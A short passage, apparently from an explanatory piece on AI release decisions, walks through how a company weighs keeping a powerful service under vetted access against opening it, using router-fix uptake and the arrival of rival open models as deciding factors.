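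Both remaining options begin with three months of vetted access, so the company can start there and decide later whether to open the service. It asks router makers how many customers have installed the fixes. Its central estimate is that opening the service is better than keeping it restricted if the fixes prevent more than about 48% of the later harm. If they prevent only 30%, the company keeps the restriction and works to get more routers updated. If an equally capable open model appears in the second month, the company recalculates at once, because the restriction may be holding back defenders more than attackers.
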